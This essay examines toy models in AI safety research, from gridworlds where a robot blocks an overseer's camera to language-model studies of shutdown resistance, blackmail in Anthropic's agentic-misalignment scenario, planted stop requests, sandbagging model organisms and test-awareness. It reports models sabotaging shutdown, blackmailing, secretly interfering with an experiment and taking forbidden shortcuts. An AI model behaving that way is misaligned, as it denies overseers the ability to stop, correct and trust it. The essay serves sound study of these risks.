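DQN scored almost perfectly when more food was always better, but no better than random when food had to stay within bounds. The handwritten rules show that the bounded task has a good solution, and the task's description doesn't imply that DQN would fail to find it. But the scores don't show whether the agents overate or went hungry, and a learner that fails after a million steps might succeed with more training or different settings.

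On the board with regrowing food, an agent that moves at random did better than everything else. Pihlakas explains that such an agent takes a while to find any food, which gives the food time to spread across the board. The agent scores well on sustainability because it is bad at finding food. He also saw DQN do notably well in 95 percent of trials and fail badly in the other 5 percent. Averaging the results or leaving out the worst runs hides failures like these.

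### The robot, the boxes and the camera

Another line of work began with *A toy model of the control problem* (2015), in which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a gridworld that nobody had yet programmed. The investor Jaan Tallinn had suggested a model that people could analyze without loaded words such as "consciousness". In Armstrong's model, a robot can push six boxes around a five-by-seven grid with a hole in one corner. Its designers want one box in the hole. A camera covers the bottom row, and a simple controller turns the robot off as soon as the camera detects a box in the hole.

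The robot earns at most 1 point, but because of noise, one box in the hole produces that point with probability 0.99. Two boxes raise this to 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999, and six raise it to 0.999999999999. The robot therefore does best by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the others into the hole, and then pushing in the box that blocked the camera.

This assumes that the penalty per step is almost zero. Armstrong calls it tiny without giving a figure. The second box adds only 0.0099 to the expected reward, so with a penalty of 0.001 per step, it would not be worth 10 extra steps. The sixth box adds about 0.0000000001, so the robot has a reason to fetch it only if the total penalty for the extra steps is smaller than that.

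The writer Gwern hosts a running version, *DQN agent in toy control problem*. To program it, Gwern and a collaborator had to fill gaps in Armstrong's description. They decided, for example, that a robot pushing against two boxes in a row moves both. They also ended each run after 1,000 steps, because the robot could push every box against a wall and then be unable to get any into the hole. They cut the probability of a reward from 0.99 to 0.8 because learning was very slow.

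Their specification also gives a point for every box that reaches the hole, whereas Armstrong's robot could earn only one in total. A second box now adds 0.8 points instead of 0.0099, about 80 times as much. By Frigg's condition this is a different model, although the pictures look the same. The DQN agent seemed to learn to push a box into the hole within 3,000 actions, and to push one into the bottom row first by 30,000. But its makers found it hard to tell what the network was doing.

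*AI Risk Demos*, also on Gwern's site, estimates that learning the full trick takes perhaps 100,000 trials. It warns that viewers might wrongly conclude that an AI has to try a bad plan many times first, so someone would always notice and shut it down. It suggests replacing DQN with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in a model of the board before making any of them. Such an agent could block the camera on its first attempt. A small search might settle on the intended plan while a larger one found the bad plan.

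Armstrong computed something similar in *Toy model of the AI control problem* (2017). He simplified the board enough for a program to work out the value of every action in every position. Each round of the calculation in effect lets the robot plan one step further ahead. With 3 rounds, the robot crashes itself quickly to limit its losses. With 6, it pushes one box into the hole and the camera turns it off, as intended. A test with 10 rounds would also have shown nothing wrong. With 17, it blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes, and with 20 it pushes in all of them.

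Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind later used a smaller version, Camera Dropbox, to test a training method (*MONA*, 2025). The board has two boxes. The agent gets 1 point for each box that goes in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. Agents that plan far enough ahead block the camera and get both boxes in. The method trains the agent to consider only its immediate reward, but adds to that reward an overseer's judgment of how useful each action will be later. The agent then has no incentive to prepare a trick whose benefit comes several steps later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

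Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the results that the DeepMind group released for neural networks trained with PPO. With ordinary training, the agent used the camera trick 91.5 percent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 percent of the time. With the new method and a perfect overseer, the rates were 0 and 99.9 percent. Heath then tried a more realistic overseer, a model trained to judge the agent's actions. The best such run also showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The intended task is to push one box into a hole, while the camera trick requires blocking the camera and pushing in two. An agent that rarely does the first is unlikely to manage the second, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that this overseer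 works.

### Working it out or watching it happen

People on the forum LessWrong have argued about whether anyone needs to run such boards. In 2022 the researcher Ram Rachum wanted to build a working version of Russell's coffee robot. Rachum explains in *All of Ram Rachum's Comments + Replies* that a big part of the appeal was to display the problem and make it relatable to people outside the field. Charlie Steiner replied that with simple gridworlds "surprises are very rare". Anyone who wants to show people the off-switch problem can describe the board and let them work out the rest.

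Steiner is right about many of these examples. Finding the optimal policy in the button grid takes a few lines of arithmetic, and running the boat race adds little to reading its rules. A demonstration may not persuade skeptics either. One commenter on Armstrong's first post said the example made the problem easy to see but also easy to dismiss, because people could say the designers should just have given the robot the obvious correct goal. Another participant in Rachum's thread doubted that running code would change the mind of someone who rejected the thought experiment.

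But people also misjudge what follows from a description. A commenter on *Toy model of the AI control problem* remembered trying to make an earlier demonstration behave deceptively and finding that, under its rules, the best move was what the humans wanted. The story of the robot and the camera sounds just as convincing whether or not the numbers support it. The makers of a running version at least have to choose numbers, and other people can check them.

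Steiner's remark is also less convincing for learning agents than for optimal policies. On DeepMind's friend-or-foe board, the agent chooses between two boxes. In one room, an opponent predicts its choice and puts the reward in the other box, so the agent has to be unpredictable. The Rainbow agent picks whichever action it rates highest, but during training it also takes some actions at random. It learned to walk into a wall and stay there until one of these random actions sent it left or right. This worked reasonably well until the researchers, as planned, had reduced the random actions to 1 percent. Someone reading the rules could work out that the agent should randomize, but would be unlikely to guess that it would do so by walking into a wall.

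Steiner also objected that gridworlds capture the essence of the problem but not of the solution, because they have no room for things like rich feedback from people. Another commenter answered that a method that fails in a small gridworld can't be trusted on a large problem. That seems right for methods that a gridworld can represent, such as limiting how far ahead an agent plans. But a method that depends on people explaining what they want in ordinary language may fail there only because the gridworld can't represent the explanation.

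### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Results that an environment's description does not reveal matter most when the reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a reward that matched what the designers wanted, then changed the environment slightly. The agents kept their skills but used them to pursue a different goal. Most of these experiments used simple video games with computer-generated levels, a richer setting than a plain gridworld.

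In the game CoinRun, an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not have learned from the reward to prefer one over the other. When the coin was placed at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

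Someone reasoning only from the environment could have predicted that the agent would follow one of the two rules, but not which one. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in the reward makes color a better guide than shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the way it learned.

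They got a stranger result when they examined the two parts that the CoinRun agent, like other agents trained with PPO, consists of. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times, leaving the place the critic rated highest. The designers had rewarded only the coin, but the actor had learned to go right and the critic to value the wall.

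An agent in a maze earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Another researcher had proposed this environment in 2019 to produce this kind of failure, so the main result was largely expected. But the game also displays the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those.

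*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same kind of maze and separates levels by whether the two goals lead to different behavior. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake still opens chests, much like one that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours for keys it can't use. A designer who tested only on the first kind of level would probably see no problem.

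*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes Monster Gridworld, where an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also collect shields, which are most useful early on, while there are still monsters around. When an agent trained on 25-step episodes was placed in 200-step episodes, it shifted partly from shields to apples, but it still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

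A version of the button grid shows why we can't infer which rule an agent has learned from its training score. Suppose an agent trains only on boards like the original, where pressing the button is worth 36 points and going straight is worth 17. It could learn to take whichever route earns more, or it could learn to press the button before doing anything else. Both rules earn 36 points on these boards. Now suppose the designers remove the stop mechanism, in a way that the agent can see, but leave the button. The first rule takes the agent straight to the goal for 42 points. The second still sends it to the button and earns 36. We can calculate each rule's score from the board, but we have to observe a trained agent to find out which rule it has learned.

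When Langosco and colleagues say that such an agent has a goal, they are describing how it behaves. By their definition, a policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the test and its path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a device following an arbitrary rule. They tried the definition on paths they had generated for the purpose in a simple gridworld. A path leading reliably to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while one that got stuck when the starting point moved had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and for the games the researchers could only propose goals that fitted the behavior they observed.

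### Does the computer only help people imagine?

Godfrey-Smith's view that computers only aid the imagination fits some of these cases better than others. He is writing about scientists who simulate planets, populations or economies. They sometimes say that "the population is inside the computer", which he finds very strange.

Armstrong's 2017 calculation is an aid to the imagination in this sense. The robot, boxes and camera are imaginary, and their rules determine the best plan at each depth. If the program's result had differed from a correct hand calculation, people would have concluded that the program had a bug.

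When a trained agent's policy differs from the one with the highest reward, the difference can be a discovery about the agent. Rainbow's policy differed in this way on the off-switch board, and the result was still useful because the researchers could explain it as a fact about Rainbow, one they expected from theory. However, the distinction between a discovery and a coding mistake is not always sharp. The researchers had chosen which move Rainbow would record when the mechanism stopped it, so they had partly decided what kind of learner they were studying.

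The trained agent differs from the fish in Volterra's equations because the learner is real. Its makers could copy the trained network into a small robot on a tiled floor, where it would choose real moves by the rule it learned in the gridworld. The equations contain no actual fish that could be moved in this way. Surprise doesn't distinguish the two cases, because exact calculations surprise people too, and someone with enough time could in principle work through a training run on paper, given the same random numbers.

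Godfrey-Smith gives "assume a three-layer neural network learning by back-propagation" as an example of how a scientist might introduce an imaginary system. A theorist can study such a network without building it, but anyone with a computer can also build one. The networks in DeepMind's agents were hardly more elaborate, with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

His account covers such things, but not as simulations. He recognizes a style of modeling in which scientists build one real system to understand another, as engineers do with wind tunnels. There is no sharp line between this style and work on model organisms such as yeast, or mice in which biologists have disabled a gene. Farquhar and colleagues also call their environments "model organisms". The name suits the networks they trained with PPO, which are real learners in an artificial world, but is less apt for the agent they computed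 exactly for Camera Dropbox, which is much closer to Armstrong's calculation.

A real learner simplifies one part of the key, because a researcher studying DQN can let the DQN agent on the board stand for other agents trained the same way. The board still stands for something quite unlike itself, and the same learner can behave very differently on two boards. In one of Pihlakas's tests, where two agents have to take turns at a single square of food, the best DQN design averaged −81.79 points when the layout changed between episodes and −5.50 when it stayed the same.

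## Language models placed in toy environments

Language models such as Claude and Gemini are networks that continue text, and companies now connect them to command lines, mailboxes and files so they can act as agents. Researchers can study how such a system behaves when faced with an off-switch by putting the product itself in an invented situation, rather than imagining its behavior or training a small substitute. Some have placed language models on the boards of DeepMind's suite, but the best-known studies use a written scenario and a few simulated tools.

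Only people read the description of a gridworld. The Rainbow agent was never told that it was in a warehouse, and it would have learned the same route if the researchers had called the gridworld a kitchen. A language model does read the description, because the prompt, the text it receives, makes up most of its environment. It has also learned from huge amounts of fiction, exam questions and writing about AI, including stories about machines that resist shutdown. In Walton's terms, the prompt is a prop that both people and the model read, and the model may fill its gaps by different principles of generation from the ones the researchers had in mind.

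### A shutdown in the middle of a math test

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, gave thirteen language models a series of math problems on a simulated computer. The model requested each problem by running a command. Partway through, it received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems, which required interfering with the shutdown. The three most capable language models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this the most comprehensive study of its kind.

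Nobody had told the models to value their survival. As in the button grid, there was a task, a device that would stop the agent from finishing it, and a way around the device. But the instructions also conflicted, and a person who received them might not have known whether to finish the problems or stop.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that this ambiguity was the cause. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they built a similar environment and tested mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro in it. The user's message tells Gemini to keep requesting tasks until it receives the word "Done" and then submit all its answers. The shutdown warning arrives with the third task, so complying means never submitting anything. The researchers then varied the wording and timing, running 1,000 episodes of each version.

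| Version | Episodes in which Gemini complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and that Gemini must comply | 84% |
| Clarified: shutdown comes before all other instructions, and Gemini should keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| Clarified, with a warning that a newer system will replace Gemini after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

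OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in samples of 500.

The 7 percent is less serious than it sounds, because Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next task as a failure, including submitting the answers early or saving them. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' percentages are not comparable.

Palisade also tried clearer instructions, with less success. According to Thorstad, a request in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. When the request specified that this applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 resisted 67 percent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 percent with the strongest wording, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, under which allowing shutdown "should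 take priority over literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, where they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts.

### What the rewording changed

Changing these prompts is like changing the step penalty in the button grid, except that the researchers had to run the language model to see the effect. Anyone can calculate from the grid's rules where the optimal policy will switch routes, but nobody could have derived the 84 percent figure from the wording of a message.

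The last version in the table, in which the shutdown comes after the task, is the most informative. Obedience to the clarified instructions is weak evidence about what a language model wants, because a model that wanted to survive might still obey a clear order to shut down. In the last version, the prompt does not give shutdown priority, yet all three models still stopped. This suggests that they had been trying to finish the task rather than to survive.

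The higher-stakes test is less convincing. The researchers added the threat of replacement only to the clarified instructions, which Gemini already followed every time. A threat could have changed the result there only if it outweighed an explicit order. If they had added it to the version with 84 percent compliance, even a mild preference for survival might have shown up.

The clarified message also changed two things at once, setting the order of priority and telling Gemini to keep requesting tasks. The researchers added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes made no request, mistaking this for the way to accept a shutdown. Some of its failures were therefore attempts to comply, and correcting that misunderstanding may account for part of the improvement. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an investigation of several such cases, found that changing the prompt or environment was by far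 the most effective way to test an explanation, but warned that it can be hard to tell exactly what a change alters. Knuuttila made the same point about the idealizations in a model.

Perfect compliance in a sample also does not rule out rare failures. If Gemini resisted in 0.3 percent of episodes, a run of 1,000 would still show no resistance about 5 percent of the time. Google DeepMind says that resistance could reappear in a larger sample or a modified environment. It concludes that this environment has too many confounding factors to reveal a survival drive, but that ambiguous instructions could still cause serious accidents.

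Thorstad gives four reasons for not inferring from Palisade's results that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake in the math test, it was a single task, Grok 4 showed most of the resistance, and clearer instructions removed it. The point about Grok 4 holds only for prompts that ask for compliance. Without such a request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

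Readers of Google DeepMind's report disagreed about whether ambiguity was the right explanation. One argued that a language model can work out that staying on helps with its task and still give more weight to an explicit order. On this view, an order about shutdown would hide the reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. Another distinguished a narrow version of this reasoning, which depends on the task in the prompt, from a general tendency toward self-preservation that training might produce. He thought people could control the narrow kind by stating their priorities in plain language, and he saw no additional evidence here of the general kind.

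The first commenter replied that no general tendency is needed. Like the coffee robot, a language model could work out separately in each task that it can't succeed if someone switches it off. Their underlying disagreement is about whether people can state a priority broad enough to cover situations they haven't thought of. Both expected that a general instruction to follow the user's intentions would not have been enough in the math test. One of them thought this was because the situation is so strange that it is hard to say what the user wants.

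### From the math test to ordinary work

A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, later reran Palisade's code on o4-mini. When the standing instructions told the model to allow shutdown, it resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With Google DeepMind's wording, it never resisted. The replication supports the claim that wording greatly affects how often the model resists in this environment, though a true rate of 1 percent could easily produce no cases in only 100 runs.

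Other researchers have moved the shutdown request into more ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents and developers doing software tasks, inserted a request to stop, and asked seven current language models to continue from there. They used 150 tasks or sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten positions for it, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a signature to see whether the request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests based on software repairs, 3.6 percent of those based on command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent of those based on developers' recorded sessions.

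The researchers had run similar tests before adding the signature check. They had also hidden 32 stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. An agent should ignore these hidden requests, because otherwise anyone who can edit a file can stop it. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Language model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped at a planted request |
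| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped when anyone asked, including whoever had edited a file. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a planted request, but it always stopped when it could check the sender. Without the signature check, Fable 5 therefore looks more resistant than Gemini. Google DeepMind had found uncertainty about which instruction took priority, whereas much of the apparent resistance here came from uncertainty about who was giving the instruction.

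Caution about the sender does not explain every failure, since 60.8 percent of those in the developers' sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In some responses, the model gave unfinished work as the reason. When a request to stop mentioned that the budget was running out, Kimi K3 treated the request as a reason to hurry and wrote that it had to apply its fix before the budget was gone. The worst wording also varied with the kind of work, which is a good reason not to rely on a single prompt.

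*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses tests designed to avoid ambiguous instructions and theatrical scenarios. Each of its seven computer tasks has an official procedure and a useful shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget without approval. Each task has eight versions, which vary conditions such as whether the rules clearly forbid the shortcut and whether the official procedure works. Ten language models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two versions of Gemini accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

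If these language models had maximized their chance of finishing the task, they would have taken useful shortcuts far more often. The behavior key from the button grid would therefore have predicted too much misbehavior here, though it would have correctly predicted that the agents would take the shortcut more often when nothing else would finish the job.

Rewording a prompt can change some findings more than others. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed language models in written scenarios about public services and gave them little direction. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60 percent of runs with the original prompt, 0 percent with one rewording and 100 percent with another. But each model's general pattern stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B kept producing documents without ever ending its run, and Qwen mostly reread files. For Qwen, a description of these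 habits would have been more reliable than a percentage from one prompt.

### When the scenario looks like a story or a test

In the math test, Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind found this in 33 percent of the failures when Gemini had no advance notice, and in 89 percent of the much smaller number of failures when it did, or about 31 percent and 14 percent of all episodes. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player would probably assume that the real challenge was to get the key without ending the game.

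On this reading, Gemini and the researchers were using the same prop in different games. The researchers were to imagine an agent facing shutdown, while Gemini's reasoning described the shutdown as a trick in a puzzle. By Frigg's condition, different claims are true in the two games, and "the agent resists its operator" may be true only in the researchers' game. This weakens the result as evidence of a survival drive. But such an agent could still do harm, because its commands affect whatever computer it is connected to, even if its reasoning describes them as moves in a game.

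The opposite worry is that language models behave well because they recognize a test. In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", a language model at a fictional company can infer from emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Several language models resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that the scenario was a test.

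That is a large difference, but the researchers did not assign the beliefs, and the runs in which Claude called the scenario real may have differed in other ways, for example by taking the threat more seriously from the start. A better test is to change what the language model has reason to believe. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) did this in the same blackmail scenario, using a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained to accept facts stated in its prompt. With no added statement, the model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs. With a statement that the deployment was real, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 runs, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared. The researchers saw no clear effect. But without the statement, Qwen had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion to remove.

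Language models also differ in how they react to such statements. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study of simulated crimes, told language models that a user was carrying out the plans in the real world. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in 4.5 percent of runs without this claim, and in 73.2 percent when it was given the claim along with another about its responsibility. DeepSeek-R1 came to rate the claim as credible in more than 90 percent of runs but never refused. GPT-5 hardly ever rated it as credible and never refused either. Accepting that a story is real therefore doesn't have one predictable effect on behavior.

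*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study, reports a case in which a language model did not behave better when it suspected a test. In the scenario, the team on a fictional research project at an AI company asks the agent to help with an experiment it has already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, including 7 of the 12 in which it wrote that the situation might be a test and 4 of the other 8. Of the eleven other language models, only Kimi K2.6 did so, in one run. The researchers developed the scenario partly by trying out versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the numbers to rank language models.

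What a language model writes may also be a poor measure of what it detects. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* points out that Claude Opus 4.8 mentions being in a test about 21 percent of the time, but when given a test transcript alongside one from real use, it picks out the test 79 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Asking directly creates another problem. When researchers in *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added a question about whether the situation was a test, language models took the question itself as a sign of one.

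A single passage can also change what kind of story the agent seems to be in. A critic of Anthropic's blackmail scenario rewrote it to resemble an ordinary change of software supplier, and expected Claude Opus 4 to accept its replacement calmly. Claude tried to prevent the change in about half of 30 runs, though only once by blackmail. The critic then deleted a passage that told Claude to consider what its situation implied for its goals, and Claude showed no self-preservation in 10 runs of one rewritten version. But deleting the passage from the original scenario did not eliminate the blackmail. Testing either scenario alone would therefore have led to the wrong general conclusion about the passage's effect.

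### Lessons from ape language

Researchers have made similar mistakes with other subjects. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with people's, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In one of the exciting early reports, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee named Nim, and he recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, who had learned that a flurry of signs for food tended to bring food.

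Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute say many scheming studies share weaknesses, such as relying on striking anecdotes and lacking control conditions. They suggest a simple control for studies in which an agent must choose between its task and a shutdown. Researchers could tell a language model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts as it does over the shutdown, the shutdown result is about contradictory instructions and is frightening only because of the cover story. This test would complement Google DeepMind's control, which removed the conflict but kept the shutdown.

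They object to the blackmail scenario because its writers removed the agent's other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure. The scenario shows that a language model can produce blackmail, but is weak evidence of how often one would do so in practice. They also compare language models to actors. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster does not reveal what he wants or how he will behave at home.

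A researcher on the blackmail study welcomed much of this criticism. He agreed that measuring a propensity, meaning how likely a language model is to do something in practice, requires good controls. But he said the blackmail study was instead a search for situations in which safety training fails. Anthropic trains Claude not to blackmail people even in strange circumstances, so one clear case is enough to show that the training did not fully work. He also answered the actor analogy by arguing that if a language model plays characters, it makes sense to talk about what a character believes and wants, and that the character that matters most is the helpful assistant people usually get.

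The reply works for the claim that such failures exist, because a counterexample to "Claude never does this" can be as contrived as the coffee robot. It doesn't justify using a percentage from a contrived scenario to estimate how often the behavior occurs in real offices, and he did not claim that it did. The actor analogy is harder to settle. Whether the blackmailer is the usual assistant under pressure or a different character called up by the scenario is an empirical question, and the critic's rewritten versions of the scenario are the kind of evidence that helps answer it.

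### Flawed on purpose

Another way to study misbehavior is to train a language model to have a particular flaw, such as giving wrong answers on certain topics. AI researchers call the result a model organism. Summerfield and colleagues criticize one such study, which found that language models would deliberately underperform when researchers had trained or instructed them to. They think the finding may show only that language models do what people train or tell them to do.

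Biologists use organisms for two purposes, and the difference helps evaluate this complaint. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* (Martín-Villuendas, 2026) distinguishes model organisms in the strict sense, such as the fruit fly, from experimental organisms. Biologists study the fruit fly because they expect many of its basic processes to occur in other animals. Its genes for dividing the body into segments, for example, helped explain how other animals develop. By contrast, the physiologist August Krogh chose a frog to study gas exchange because its unusually permeable skin made the process easy to observe. Many other vertebrates lack this feature, so later experiments were needed to find out how far his results applied to them.

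A language model with a deliberate flaw is much more like Krogh's frog than like the fruit fly, because its makers choose the flaw to make a question testable, such as whether a detection method works. Summerfield and colleagues are right that the model provides no evidence about how common the flaw is, so it would be a mistake to treat it like the fruit fly. But that is no reason to avoid using it, just as the rarity of permeable skin is no reason to avoid using the frog.

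Suppose a detection method catches 90 percent of the language models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of sound ones. If 10 of 1,000 new models have the flaw naturally, the method will find 9 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so an alarm is probably false. If 100 have it, the method will find 90 and raise 45 false alarms, so an alarm is probably correct. Tests on deliberately flawed models provide the 90 percent figure, but they don't show how common the flaw is in new models. Even the 90 percent carries over only if natural flaws resemble the ones that researchers put in.

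Martín-Villuendas adds that the same organism can move from one category to the other. An experimental organism may become a standard one when a community builds shared methods and databases around it. This makes results easier to compare, but it can also steer researchers towards questions that suit the organism. Something similar may be happening with the blackmail scenario, which researchers were still using in November 2026. AI research also has a difficulty that biology lacks. Biyani and colleagues warn that well-known test scenarios can end up in the training data of later language models, which may then recognize them. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but researchers need new scenarios to find out how far that progress extends.

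### A small network in place of a large one

Researchers often experiment on small networks because the largest ones are expensive to train and closed to outsiders. An argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan might justify this, though she developed it for a different use of machine learning. Scientists train networks to recognize skin cancer or predict the climate. Some philosophers doubt that such a network can help anyone understand cancer or the climate, because it finds patterns by manipulating long lists of numbers, which doesn't resemble how cancer develops in skin.

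Sullivan answers that the same objection would rule out toy models. The economist Thomas Schelling put two groups of people on a checkerboard and let them move if too few of their neighbors belonged to their own group. The board ends up segregated even if everyone's preference is weak. No city is like this board, where moving is free and institutions don't discriminate. But on a reading Sullivan takes from Nguyen, the model supports the true claim that cities whose residents have such preferences are susceptible to segregation. With a suitable key, a network can support claims about skin in the same way. For readers who reject this view of representation, Sullivan suggests that idealizations can help people understand what is possible even if the model represents nothing. Evidence from outside the model then has to connect it to the world. On either view, people should ask whether a particular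 idealization fails, not whether the network looks like its target.

When the target is another network, the worry about resemblance almost disappears, because small and large language models usually have the same kind of architecture and learn to predict text in much the same way. But even a small language model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so it is harder to understand than Schelling's board, where anyone can follow the moves and see why the groups separate. Sullivan accepts that networks are complex, and notes that people need a second idealized model, an interpretability method, to find out which features a network relies on. A researcher who uses a small network to explain a large one may therefore need two keys, one from the method's output to the small network and another from the small network to the large one.

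The main idealization is size, and it fails if the behavior being studied depends on size. The three most capable language models Palisade tested resisted most, so an experiment on a weak one might have found almost nothing. A small model can also show a problem that a larger one lacks. With the signature check available, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop more often than any other language model in the command-line tests, often because it found the request suspicious, and few of those responses used the check. Fable 5 never failed to stop under the same conditions, so a developer who had studied only Qwen would have expected a problem that Fable 5 did not have.

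Sullivan's argument extends to small networks if the conclusion is equally modest. A flaw in a small network shows that training of this kind can produce it, which gives developers a reason to look for it in larger ones. To support a stronger claim, researchers can train networks of several sizes and see whether the flaw grows or fades, much as a physicist polishes a surface to see how objects move as friction decreases. That would support a prediction about somewhat larger networks, but it would be a weaker guide to behavior that requires an ability none of the small networks has, such as recognizing that a scenario is a test.
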